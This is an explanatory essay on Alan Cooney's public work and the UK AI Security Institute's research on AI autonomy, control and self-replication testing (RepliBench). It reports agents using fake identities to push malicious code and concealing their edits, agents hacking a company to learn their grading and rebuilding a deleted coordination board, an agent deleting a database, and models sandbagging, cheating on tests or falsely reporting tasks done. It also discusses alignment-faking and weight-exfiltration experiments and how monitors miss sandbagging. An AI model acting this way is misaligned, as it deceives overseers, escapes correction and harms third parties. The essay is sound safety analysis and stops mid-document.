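# Alan Cooney's public case for treating AI autonomy as a source of risk

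## Who Alan Cooney is and what he has said in public

Alan Cooney is an AI safety researcher who has led the work on autonomous systems at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. Autonomous systems are AI systems that take actions on their own rather than only answering questions. AISI treats them as one of a few risks serious enough for a government to study directly. The worry is roughly that a system able to carry out long tasks without supervision can also do harm that nobody catches in time, and that a sufficiently capable one could get around people's attempts to correct or stop it.

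Cooney has helped make that case, but nearly always with others, as a co-author, the head of a team, or one of several speakers on a panel. Very little of the argument is on record as his alone, so it matters who said which parts.

### His job

In December 2024, Cooney's title was Head of Autonomous Systems, according to the OECD's *Alan Cooney*, a speaker biography for a conference that month. His team assessed the capabilities and risks of models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. His undated staff page at the AI Security Institute, also titled *Alan Cooney*, lists him as Head of Autonomous Systems & Control. In this field, "control" means the restrictions and monitoring that keep an AI system from doing damage even if its goals turn out to be bad.

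It is unclear whether he still holds that post in late 2026. The best evidence is job adverts, and it is weak. One advert, reposted on Jobijoba, is for an eleven-person team researching control and lists Cooney as its lead. Another, an undated advert from the AI Security Institute, is for a lead on cyber and autonomous systems capabilities and lists control as a different lead's responsibility. The institute has also advertised for recruits to a combined Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, in a notice titled *Expression of Interest*. Plausibly, the institute merged autonomous systems with cyber at some point and Cooney kept responsibility for control, but nothing public seems to confirm this.

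Before working in AI safety, Cooney was an investment consultant and founded a start-up, Skyhook, which was acquired in 2023. He entered the field through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. His mentor there was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Alan Cooney*. MATS now lists Cooney as a mentor, with "Control, Monitoring" as his focus.

### AISI and its definition of the risk

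The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 by ministerial decision, without legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical paper on AI governance, counts this against the institute's legitimacy. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models before and after their developers release them. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The department announced the change of name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. The new name came with a stronger emphasis on national security.

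The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, still lists autonomous systems as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence. AISI's definition covers misuse that escalates beyond the control of the person who started it, as well as "systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight", which can cause harm without anyone intending it.

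The second half of the definition is broader than it looks. It covers an agent that does damage overnight while nobody is watching, even if its owner could have stopped it at any moment by checking on it. That is a fairly ordinary failure of supervision. The research area's urgency comes from a stronger claim in the same document, that models may increasingly be able to cause catastrophic harm autonomously. AISI says the team's purpose is to find out whether the most advanced systems have enough control and enough alignment (goals that match what people want) for their capabilities. In principle, either would be enough, because a system is safe if it never attempts a catastrophe or if it would fail when it tried.

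AISI's focus has changed over time. In a January 2024 notice carried by WiredGov, the institute sought a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead" to study uncontrolled self-improvement and autonomous replication, in which AI systems copy themselves to other computers and keep running there. No public source connects Cooney to this post. An undated advert for the Autonomous Systems team, reposted on universitypositions.eu, adds manipulation and deception to those two topics. By the time of the research agenda, AISI was still studying which abilities would be dangerous, but its central question was whether models can subvert the measures meant to contain them. The extra word in Cooney's title is consistent with that shift.

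The team looks for dangerous abilities using methods from nuclear power and aviation. One, fault tree analysis, starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Another, system-theoretic process analysis, examines who or what is supposed to control each part of a system and how that control could go wrong. The team then breaks each worrying ability into smaller skills, maps which skills depend on which, and builds tests for them, often with simulated websites and networks. This lets AISI measure parts of an ability well before any model has all of it. The tests' usefulness depends heavily on the breakdown being right, since a model might reach the same end by a route the team didn't map.

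### The terms, with a washing machine

When a chatbot suggests a washing machine, the person reading the suggestion decides whether to buy it. An *AI agent* with a web browser and the person's card details can buy the machine itself. The underlying model may be identical, but the agent has tools and can take a series of actions with them towards a goal, so it can make a bad purchase without anyone checking the choice first.

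Definitions vary a little. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes agents in much this way but uses "agentic AI" only for several agents that divide up a task and work on it together over extended periods with little supervision. The problem that concerns Cooney's team can arise with a single agent.

*Autonomy* is how much an AI system can do, and for how long, without a person directing or checking it. An agent that asks before every payment has less autonomy than one that reports its spending at the end of the month. *Human oversight* is people's ability to see what the system is doing and to correct or stop it, in this case through a purchase log, a spending limit and a button that cancels an order. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean less oversight, because an owner can check daily on an agent that could have worked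 alone for a month. But most of an agent's appeal is not having to check on it, which is presumably why the two so often trade off in practice.

If the job is a whole kitchen, the agent has to measure the room, choose and order units, schedule deliveries in a workable order and book a fitter. This is a *long-horizon task*, one with many dependent steps over an extended time. A wrong measurement on the first day means that, in the fourth week, the worktop doesn't fit. Length affects security as well as quality. The AI Security Institute notes in its agenda that research on controlling AI systems has typically assumed that a system would carry out any attack over a fairly short period. The Institute lists growing ability at long-running tasks among the developments that could make existing control techniques ineffective.

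*Loss of control* is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the washing machine example, this would happen if the owner cancelled the card and the agent kept ordering through an account it had opened for itself. Buying the wrong machine would only be a mistake, and the shop would probably take it back.

Researchers distinguish between a model's *capability*, which is what it can do if it tries, and its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. One agent might be able to open a new bank account but never do so, while another might keep trying and fail the bank's identity check. Showing that a model can do something is therefore not evidence that it tends to do it, but people who quote tests of AI autonomy often confuse the two.

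AISI studies both capabilities and propensities, though its agenda presents the propensity tests mostly as future work. They would cover tendencies towards self-preservation and evading controls, including behaviour too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Capabilities and propensities can also be hard to separate in the laboratory. The agenda discusses at length "sandbagging", where a model underperforms on purpose. If a model recognises a test and holds back, that propensity makes its score understate what it can do, so taking a failed capability test as reassurance assumes that the model tried.

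### What Cooney has said himself

His most prominent public appearance on this subject was a panel at an OECD conference on AI and work on 13 December 2024. Michael Schönstein, head of general digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery, moderated the hour-long session, "Agentic AI: Balancing opportunities and risks in the age of intelligent agents". According to the OECD's *Conference Agenda*, the other speakers were Yuko Harayama of the Global Partnership on AI's expert support centre in Tokyo, Jesse Dunietz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of the more alarming forecasts about AI.

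The OECD planned to record the conference sessions and offer replays to registered participants, according to its *All Sessions* page. Its AI policy team singled out the agentic AI recording for recommendation in a review of the year, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*. That session would have been a good place to hear Cooney's case challenged, but no transcript or written summary seems to be public. There also seems to be no public essay or interview in which Cooney sets out the argument under his own name.

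The blurb on the OECD's *Agentic AI* session page does exist in writing. In it, the organisers describe systems that pursue complex goals with minimal direct supervision, and they name the risks as labour displacement, agents that take incorrect or undesired actions, and systemic harms with unintended consequences. The OECD wrote the blurb to advertise a discussion among people who disagree, so it would be wrong to quote it as Cooney's view. It would also be misleading, because the blurb lists job losses first and doesn't mention self-copying or the evasion of human control, which his team worked on.

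The biographies add little. They are in the third person and nearly identical across sites. They describe what his team does but not why it should do it.

### What he has signed with others

The most direct statement with Cooney's name on it is the abstract of *RepliBench*, an April 2025 paper by Black, Stickland and colleagues that introduces tests for the component skills of autonomous replication. They open by calling uncontrolled replication "a critical safety risk", though they found that the models of the time posed no credible threat of it. Cooney is the last of ten authors. In machine learning the last place often goes to the senior person who oversaw the work, which would match his job at the time, but this convention doesn't show who wrote which sentence. It's fair to say that Cooney co-wrote a paper making this claim, but not to attribute the argument to him personally.

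The other paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, has a much longer author list and deals with oversight. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. By reading this text, the chain of thought, people may be able to spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks, a model of the current design has to use the text as working memory, so the long planning that the worst harms would probably require should leave some trace in it. But they caution that a model might hide the incriminating part, that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that new training methods or model designs could make the text unreadable or unnecessary. They recommend monitoring it alongside other safety measures.

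Cooney is one of the paper's 41 authors, who come from AISI, several AI companies, universities and non-profit groups. According to a note in the paper, it represents the individual authors' views and not necessarily those of their institutions. Because Cooney signed as an individual, the paper is better evidence of what he personally believes than an official document would be. But a text that 41 researchers can all accept is unlikely to contain anyone's most distinctive opinions. The paper supports a modest claim, that Cooney thinks people's ability to see what AI agents are doing is valuable and could disappear.

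### What the institute has published without names

Most of the record is unsigned. The main item is AISI's research agenda, whose section on autonomous systems describes the team Cooney led. He may well have drafted some of it, but AISI published it as an institution, in the first person plural, and other people review a civil servant's draft before it appears on a government website. The same goes for the posts the institute collects under *Cyber and Autonomous Systems*, which cover both the self-copying tests and simulated cyberattacks.

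Some of the more recent writing is even less closely connected to Cooney. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and filed it under a different heading, "Model Transparency". In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its account at length in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Both reports bear on the argument about autonomy, but neither is evidence of what Cooney thinks.

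Unsigned documents also tend to hide disagreement. Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, discusses it under his own name in *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 post about his decision to leave. He writes that developers already agree on the details of risks such as the misuse of AI for biological harm and have defences in place, but that there is "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details" for loss of control. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had control measures running, so the researchers had to build imitation defences and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitoring of this kind.

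## Why an AI system that acts on its own could escape control

AISI has made its case for worrying about autonomy in parts, mostly between April 2025 and October 2026. Together, these parts form an argument with four premises.

1. AI agents take many steps with few human checks, so a mistake or a bad aim can do harm before anyone notices. The institute comes closest to this in a follow-up to an incident in its own tests. There, AISI (2026) explains that it matters how models misbehave because people increasingly use them "to carry out long tasks without human supervision".
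2. Independence from human oversight is useful for a wide range of goals. Black and colleagues make this claim in the post that announced RepliBench.
3. Models may be failing to escape because they lack the ability, and not because they lack a motive. This is also from the RepliBench post.
4. An escape would be hard to reverse. The same post warns that the harms of self-copying "may be especially difficult to reverse if they occur".

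The post is unsigned but refers to the RepliBench paper as "our recent paper", so it's reasonable to credit the last three premises jointly to Cooney and his nine co-authors.

The first premise doesn't depend on the others, because it requires only an honest mistake. The other three describe a worse case, in which an agent has a reason to escape its overseers, may one day be able to, and would be hard to bring back.

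The harms that Black and colleagues name are fairly modest, ranging from "a particularly malignant spam bot" to an agent that enables costly cyberattacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, goes further and gives "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as the worst case. It calls this outcome uncertain and says many experts take it seriously.

### Long tasks and few checks

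There is decent evidence that people are giving agents more freedom to act. For the Trends Report, AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI models to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let an agent carry out transfers and trades, where earlier ones had mostly let it read and analyse data. But AISI counted listings, so the figures don't show how many people used the tools or how closely they supervised the agents.

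Harm of this kind has also happened outside a laboratory. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that was doing a routine job at a company in April 2026. The agent ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and every backup. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent had any goal other than finishing the job.

But the company chose to give an agent that much access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as something designers can set independently of capability. Even with a very capable agent, the user's role can range from operator, who does most of the steering, to observer, who only watches. If that's right, the first premise describes a decision that people keep making but could make differently.

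### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, who shared the OECD panel with Cooney, has developed this idea at length, mainly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor.

Narayanan and Kapoor split the route to loss of control into two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems more power, meaning more ability to change their environment. Then the powerful systems act against people's interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can block the first step, so they work on alignment, which is supposed to block the second. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step instead. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but think people can decide how much power to give AI systems.

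They prefer measures from ordinary engineering and computer security to having a person approve every action. They expect such approval to fail, because the person will either start approving actions without checking them or lose business to a competitor who skips the step. An operator can instead give an agent only the access its task requires, monitor it for unusual behaviour, install circuit breakers that halt it past a set threshold, and make its actions reversible. The database agent would have done much less harm under almost any of these measures.

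*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that organisations extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Partly for this reason, the paper classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, including the case of an agent that escapes and copies itself. "Speculative" here means that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is, not that the risk is silly to study.

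The essay's optimism depends on companies taking the precautions available to them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say that known control methods would have prevented this. But they admit they were too confident that companies would use such methods, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before release.

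They still think control is a better investment than alignment, at the margin, and are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments pay for it. Verma (2026) is less hopeful, arguing in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has already fallen behind, and that people can't contain what they can't detect. Detection is probably the main point of disagreement, because least access and circuit breakers work well against an agent whose misbehaviour is visible, but less well if the agent has learned to hide it.

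### Whether models have a motive

The second premise is about means and ends, and doesn't assume that machines have a survival instinct. An agent can't finish its job if somebody switches it off, whatever the job is. Avoiding shutdown is therefore useful for many different goals, just as money is useful to people who want very different things.

How useful escaping control would be depends on the agent's goal. An agent booking a restaurant table gains nothing by moving to another server, and a failed attempt would get it shut down. Escape is more plausibly useful for long, ambitious tasks that oversight interferes with. Even then, a model might not identify the advantage or act on it.

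Black and colleagues rely on two sets of experiments. In one, researchers gave models a goal, and some tried to disable oversight mechanisms and copy themselves out of human control to achieve it. In the other, researchers at Anthropic rewarded a model during training for behaviour that conflicted with its existing values. The model behaved deceptively to preserve those values, and tried to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Black and colleagues conclude that models can recognise that independence is useful, and that the main barriers to escape "may relate to models' capabilities, rather than their motivations".

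The obvious objection is that the experiments were contrived, since researchers supplied the goal in one and the conflict of values in the other. Results from situations designed to elicit bad behavior from a model are weak evidence of how likely it is to escape in ordinary use. The post limits its claim with the phrase "under the right conditions".

The RepliBench tests also produced some evidence against the third premise. A few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. In those runs, something like unwillingness at least partly kept the models from completing the tasks.

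By December 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging. In a few cases, models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI cautions that its monitor could have missed sandbagging that left no trace in the text. Still, the third premise looked fairly weak at that point, because researchers could produce the motive in a laboratory but nobody at AISI had seen it arise unprompted.

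### The July 2026 incident

Seven months later AISI had a much less comfortable result. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team ran seven models 122 times in total. Agents took unsanctioned action online in 10 of those runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs involved at nine, which leaves this breakdown:

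| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

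The conditions were very permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told them to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs it had also misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe wrongly that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. The misconfigured prompt can't be the whole explanation, because an agent behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

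This is strong evidence for the first premise. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but no alert came until the morning of the 28th, and it came from general security monitoring not designed to watch the test. Once people looked, they ended every run within an hour. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a less alarming lesson, that testers should watch tests as they happen and be able to stop them. He is probably right that this would have prevented most of the trouble. But even AISI, which exists to study this risk, left the agents unwatched, so it seems optimistic to expect better from a typical business.

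The evidence on motive is more mixed. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, replies in the same article that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those routes look useful. He adds that developers still haven't managed to prevent this, despite enormous commercial reasons to do so.

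An agent might also have believed that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This makes innocent confusion a less convincing explanation, though what a model writes may be a poor guide to what drives it. Newport makes that complaint about OpenAI's reading of its own agents' reasoning in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, citing research in which models invented plausible explanations unrelated to how they reached an answer.

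Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the results would not show that they would behave well outside tests.

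The incident supports part of the third premise, because a model seriously overstepped its limits without being told to, which AISI hadn't seen so clearly before. But the model was trying to solve the challenge, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment separating it from AISI's other systems. The incident therefore isn't evidence of a desire for independence. The OpenAI case is closer to what Black and colleagues had in mind, since those agents did leave their test environment, apparently because getting out helped them with the task.

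### Whether people could undo an escape

Neither case tests the fourth premise very well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places both at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. Yet AISI's staff could still stop their agents, and did so quickly once they knew. According to FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents in the OpenAI case reached the internet but never copied themselves out. Their weights kept running on OpenAI's computers.

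Self-copying is different because a developer can switch off its own machines but may not be able to find every copy on someone else's. This reasoning is partly sound, but a large model needs expensive hardware that somebody owns and pays for, so copies might be easier to find than the premise implies.

OpenAI had some trouble controlling its agents even while the model weights were still in its possession. The agents had turned an internal software system into a message board, where they shared credentials and assignments for weeks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating.

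## What the tests of self-copying show

Researchers can't safely stage a loss of control to find out whether it would happen, so they test for abilities that would probably come first. Self-copying is a good candidate because it would make an escape harder to undo, and because much of the work consists of tasks with a clear result, such as renting a computer. A tendency to seek power would be far harder to score. The AI Security Institute tracks self-replication as one of the "precursor capabilities" that a catastrophic loss of control would require.

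"Require" is probably too strong, because the OpenAI agents that re-created their message board caused their overseers real trouble without their weights ever leaving the company's computers. But self-copying is a part of the problem that researchers can measure, and in early 2025 few had tried. According to Black and colleagues, earlier tests covered parts of it, such as whether an agent could copy weights from one machine to another or set up a basic successor.

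### Four abilities

Black and colleagues divide self-copying into four abilities. The agent has to obtain its own model weights, which a developer normally guards. It has to get them running on a new computer. It has to acquire resources, meaning the money or computing power to keep the copy going. It also has to persist, which means holding on to the new computer and staying out of human control for an extended period.

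These break down further into 20 families of tasks. A family can include easier and harder variants of the same job. In the family about taking model weights, for instance, the security ranges from weak to strong. Other families involve signing up for a cloud computing account, passing an identity check, and making a copy that can make another copy.

The published counts of tasks and models conflict. The paper's abstract lists 86 tasks and five models. The post announcing the paper lists seven models, and gives the number of tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. The headline results are the same in both because they are fractions of the 20 task families.

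### The results in April 2025

The best model in the original tests was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. It scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when Black and colleagues counted only the hardest variants. (Pass@10 is the chance that a model solves a task at least once in ten attempts.)

Models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They could rent suitable machines from a cloud provider and handle cryptocurrency payments. They could also write programs that spread by themselves and take model weights protected by simple security. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

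The models failed the identity check completely. They also struggled to get past more realistic defences around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. These weaknesses matter more than their share of the 20 families suggests. Plenty of ordinary business software rents servers and makes payments, but a self-copying agent would be dangerous mostly because it could get past real security and stay out. The figure of 15 out of 20 therefore overstates how close the models were to being fully able to copy themselves.

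Black and colleagues expected the identity check to become easier to pass soon, because image generators had improved since the test. They also warned that the full ability to self-copy could emerge with progress in the weak areas "or with human assistance". A person who lent an agent a passport would remove one of the main obstacles even if the model did not improve.

### Ten attempts and four stages

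A score of 50% pass@10 can reflect a weaker skill than it seems to. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If p is 6.7%, a model fails the task about fourteen times out of fifteen. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5, so the model's pass@10 is still about 50%.

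Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the consequences of failing. An agent can get an online form wrong nine times and still try again, but if it sets off an alarm while taking its own weights, it may not get a second try.

Self-copying also requires all four abilities in the same run. If an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each one, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding at all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The table shows the result for other success rates.

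| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@10 for one stage | Four stages in a row, one attempt at each |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | 0.002% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 66% |

A model can have respectable pass@10 scores on every component and almost no chance of completing the whole chain. But raising the success rate on each stage from 50% to 90% raises the chance of completing the chain from 6% to 66%, so an ability that looks negligible could appear quite suddenly. I think this is the best reason to test components, since a test of the whole chain would show very little progress until late.

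In practice, the stages aren't independent. Early success may make later stages easier, while having to stay undetected throughout makes every stage harder. An agent could also try repeatedly. With a 6% chance of completing the chain each time, it would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in ten full attempts, if nobody noticed the first nine.

### What a failed test rules out

Black and colleagues conclude that, under their breakdown of the problem, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". They don't claim that a model that passed every test could replicate. It might still be unable to combine the tasks, or might fail against real security.

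Even the narrow inference holds only if the model tried, and in some of the April failures it clearly did not. Black and colleagues noticed refusals and skipped steps. Models also reported finishing tasks when they had done nothing, or ended a run early despite instructions not to. AISI staff found related problems, including refusals and faulty tool use, when they reviewed 6,390 test transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

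Sandbagging, unlike a refusal, may not be visible in a transcript. AISI confirmed in its Trends Report that models can subtly underperform when told to. It tested two ways of catching them, a monitor that reads what the model writes and a probe that looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. The probe worked well on small models, but both methods lost accuracy on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools, possibly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from honest mistakes. RepliBench consists largely of complex tasks with tools, so sandbagging might well go unnoticed there. AISI had seen no model sandbag unprompted, so the possibility justifies little more than caution about low scores.

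Scores can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that cheats can get credit for a skill it lacks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI examined for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Cheating makes a pass weaker evidence of a skill, but it gives no reason to think that a model that failed has the skill.

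The breakdown may also leave out some routes. For example, an identity check blocks an agent from opening a bank account, but an agent that can pay in cryptocurrency may not need an account. A larger gap is that an agent could copy itself without stealing the model's weights. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. The scaffold is tiny compared with the model, and an agent could copy only the scaffold, with every copy sending its requests to the same model on the developer's computers.

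Spreading this way seems less dangerous, because the developer could stop all the copies by cutting off their access to the model, though it would first have to work out which customer accounts they were using. And if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, there are no guarded weights to steal. In December 2025, AISI cited external data that put the best open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

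### How much computing a test allows

A model can also fail because the test stopped too soon. Evaluators normally limit how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) an agent can use on a task. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported tests with higher limits. About 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

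Longer tasks need more computing, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. AISI measures this with a time horizon, here the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones, so a low cap also made progress look slower than it was. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

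AISI ran these experiments on cyber, software, mathematics, academic and healthcare tasks, but not on RepliBench. The effect also varied by task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can do this for much of self-copying, since it can see whether a program runs. Keeping a copy running for weeks is also a very long task, so the ability that models seemed worst at may be the one that a capped test understates most. This is a guess that could be tested.

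Allowing ten attempts only partly solves the problem, because extra attempts don't help if every one runs out of tokens at the same point. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, sensibly suggests that a raw score is fine if spending more barely changes it, but that the measure has to take spending into account if spending more brings high returns.

### Results since then

AISI later reported that the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11. These are success rates on part of the benchmark, so they can't be compared directly with the April 2025 counts of task families above 50% pass@10.

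A model can also average 60% while failing often at some stages. If it succeeds 95% of the time at two stages and 25% of the time at the other two, its chance of getting through all four is only about 6%. The real results were similarly uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to get copies running and to keep access to the machines. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

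AISI doesn't seem to have published newer RepliBench scores. No title or summary on its blog between January and late October 2026 mentions any. The blog does contain evidence that models have become better at joining steps together, at least in cybersecurity. In December 2025, models had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in one of AISI's simulated attacks, even when AISI tested each stage separately. By early May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations from start to finish.

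That same month, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI agents instructed to copy themselves could complete the whole process in a test setting. RepliBench couldn't have produced this result because, as Air and colleagues note, it scores the components of self-replication only separately.

Cybersecurity experts were cautious about what the result meant outside the laboratory. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This is a good point about monitored networks, but AISI's own experience in July, when agents misbehaved for days before an alert, suggests that not every network is watched closely.

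Smaller models would be easier to move and could run on cheaper hardware. Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

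If the test results are right, they weaken the argument that copies would be easy to find because they need expensive computers. But the tests left out some security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics also object that the model directing the experiments ran elsewhere, and deny that the results show self-replication at all. The model's location matters because copies that depend on a model elsewhere stop working when its owner turns it off.

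## Why governments should track these abilities before release

In April 2025, no model could manage all the parts of copying itself. Eighteen months later, Zhou and Freeman reported that stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. The policy argument for testing is about how people should use an interval like that, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The abilities are improving fast.
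2. The harm may be hard to undo, so reacting afterwards may not work.
3. Safeguards take time to build.
4. The warning therefore has to come before the ability is complete, while models are still failing.

### Who makes the argument

Black and colleagues describe "a clear upward trend" in RepliBench scores and conclude that better safeguards and early warning systems need to exist before the abilities fully emerge. They offer the benchmark as evidence that policymakers and AI developers can use to choose those safeguards. Their call for early warning makes little sense unless safeguards are slow to build, though they don't say this explicitly. Their post proposes no law, and no public source shows Cooney endorsing one.

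The government had made much the same argument 17 months earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) warned that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". The department asked the new institute to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and expected its tests to give early warning. The department already planned to test for autonomous replication, so RepliBench looks more like an attempt to carry out this plan than a new argument for it.

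On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, made a similar argument in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He reported a clear upward trend over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security, and said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic". But his evidence for the trend was about chemistry and biology questions. He discussed autonomous agents as a forecast, and admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks from them. Two months later, RepliBench provided some of the missing evidence about agents.

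### What a trend adds to a pass or fail

Because a test of the whole self-copying chain shows little until late, any notice has to come from repeated scores on the component skills.

Suppose models score 30% on a set of component tasks in January and 50% in July. At that rate they will reach 90% the following July. If better protection for model weights takes nine months to install, the work has to start by October, when models still fail about four tasks in ten. Governments could not work out that deadline from the 50% score alone.

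A trend also helps with what Black and colleagues call "inability-based safety cases", arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. These arguments no longer hold once models can do it, and a trend gives a rough idea of when that will be.

The projection is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The test conditions have to stay the same from one model to the next, including how much computing each model may use, since AISI found that a low limit on computing made progress on cyber tasks look slower than it was. Progress also may not follow a straight line.

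### Why a state body

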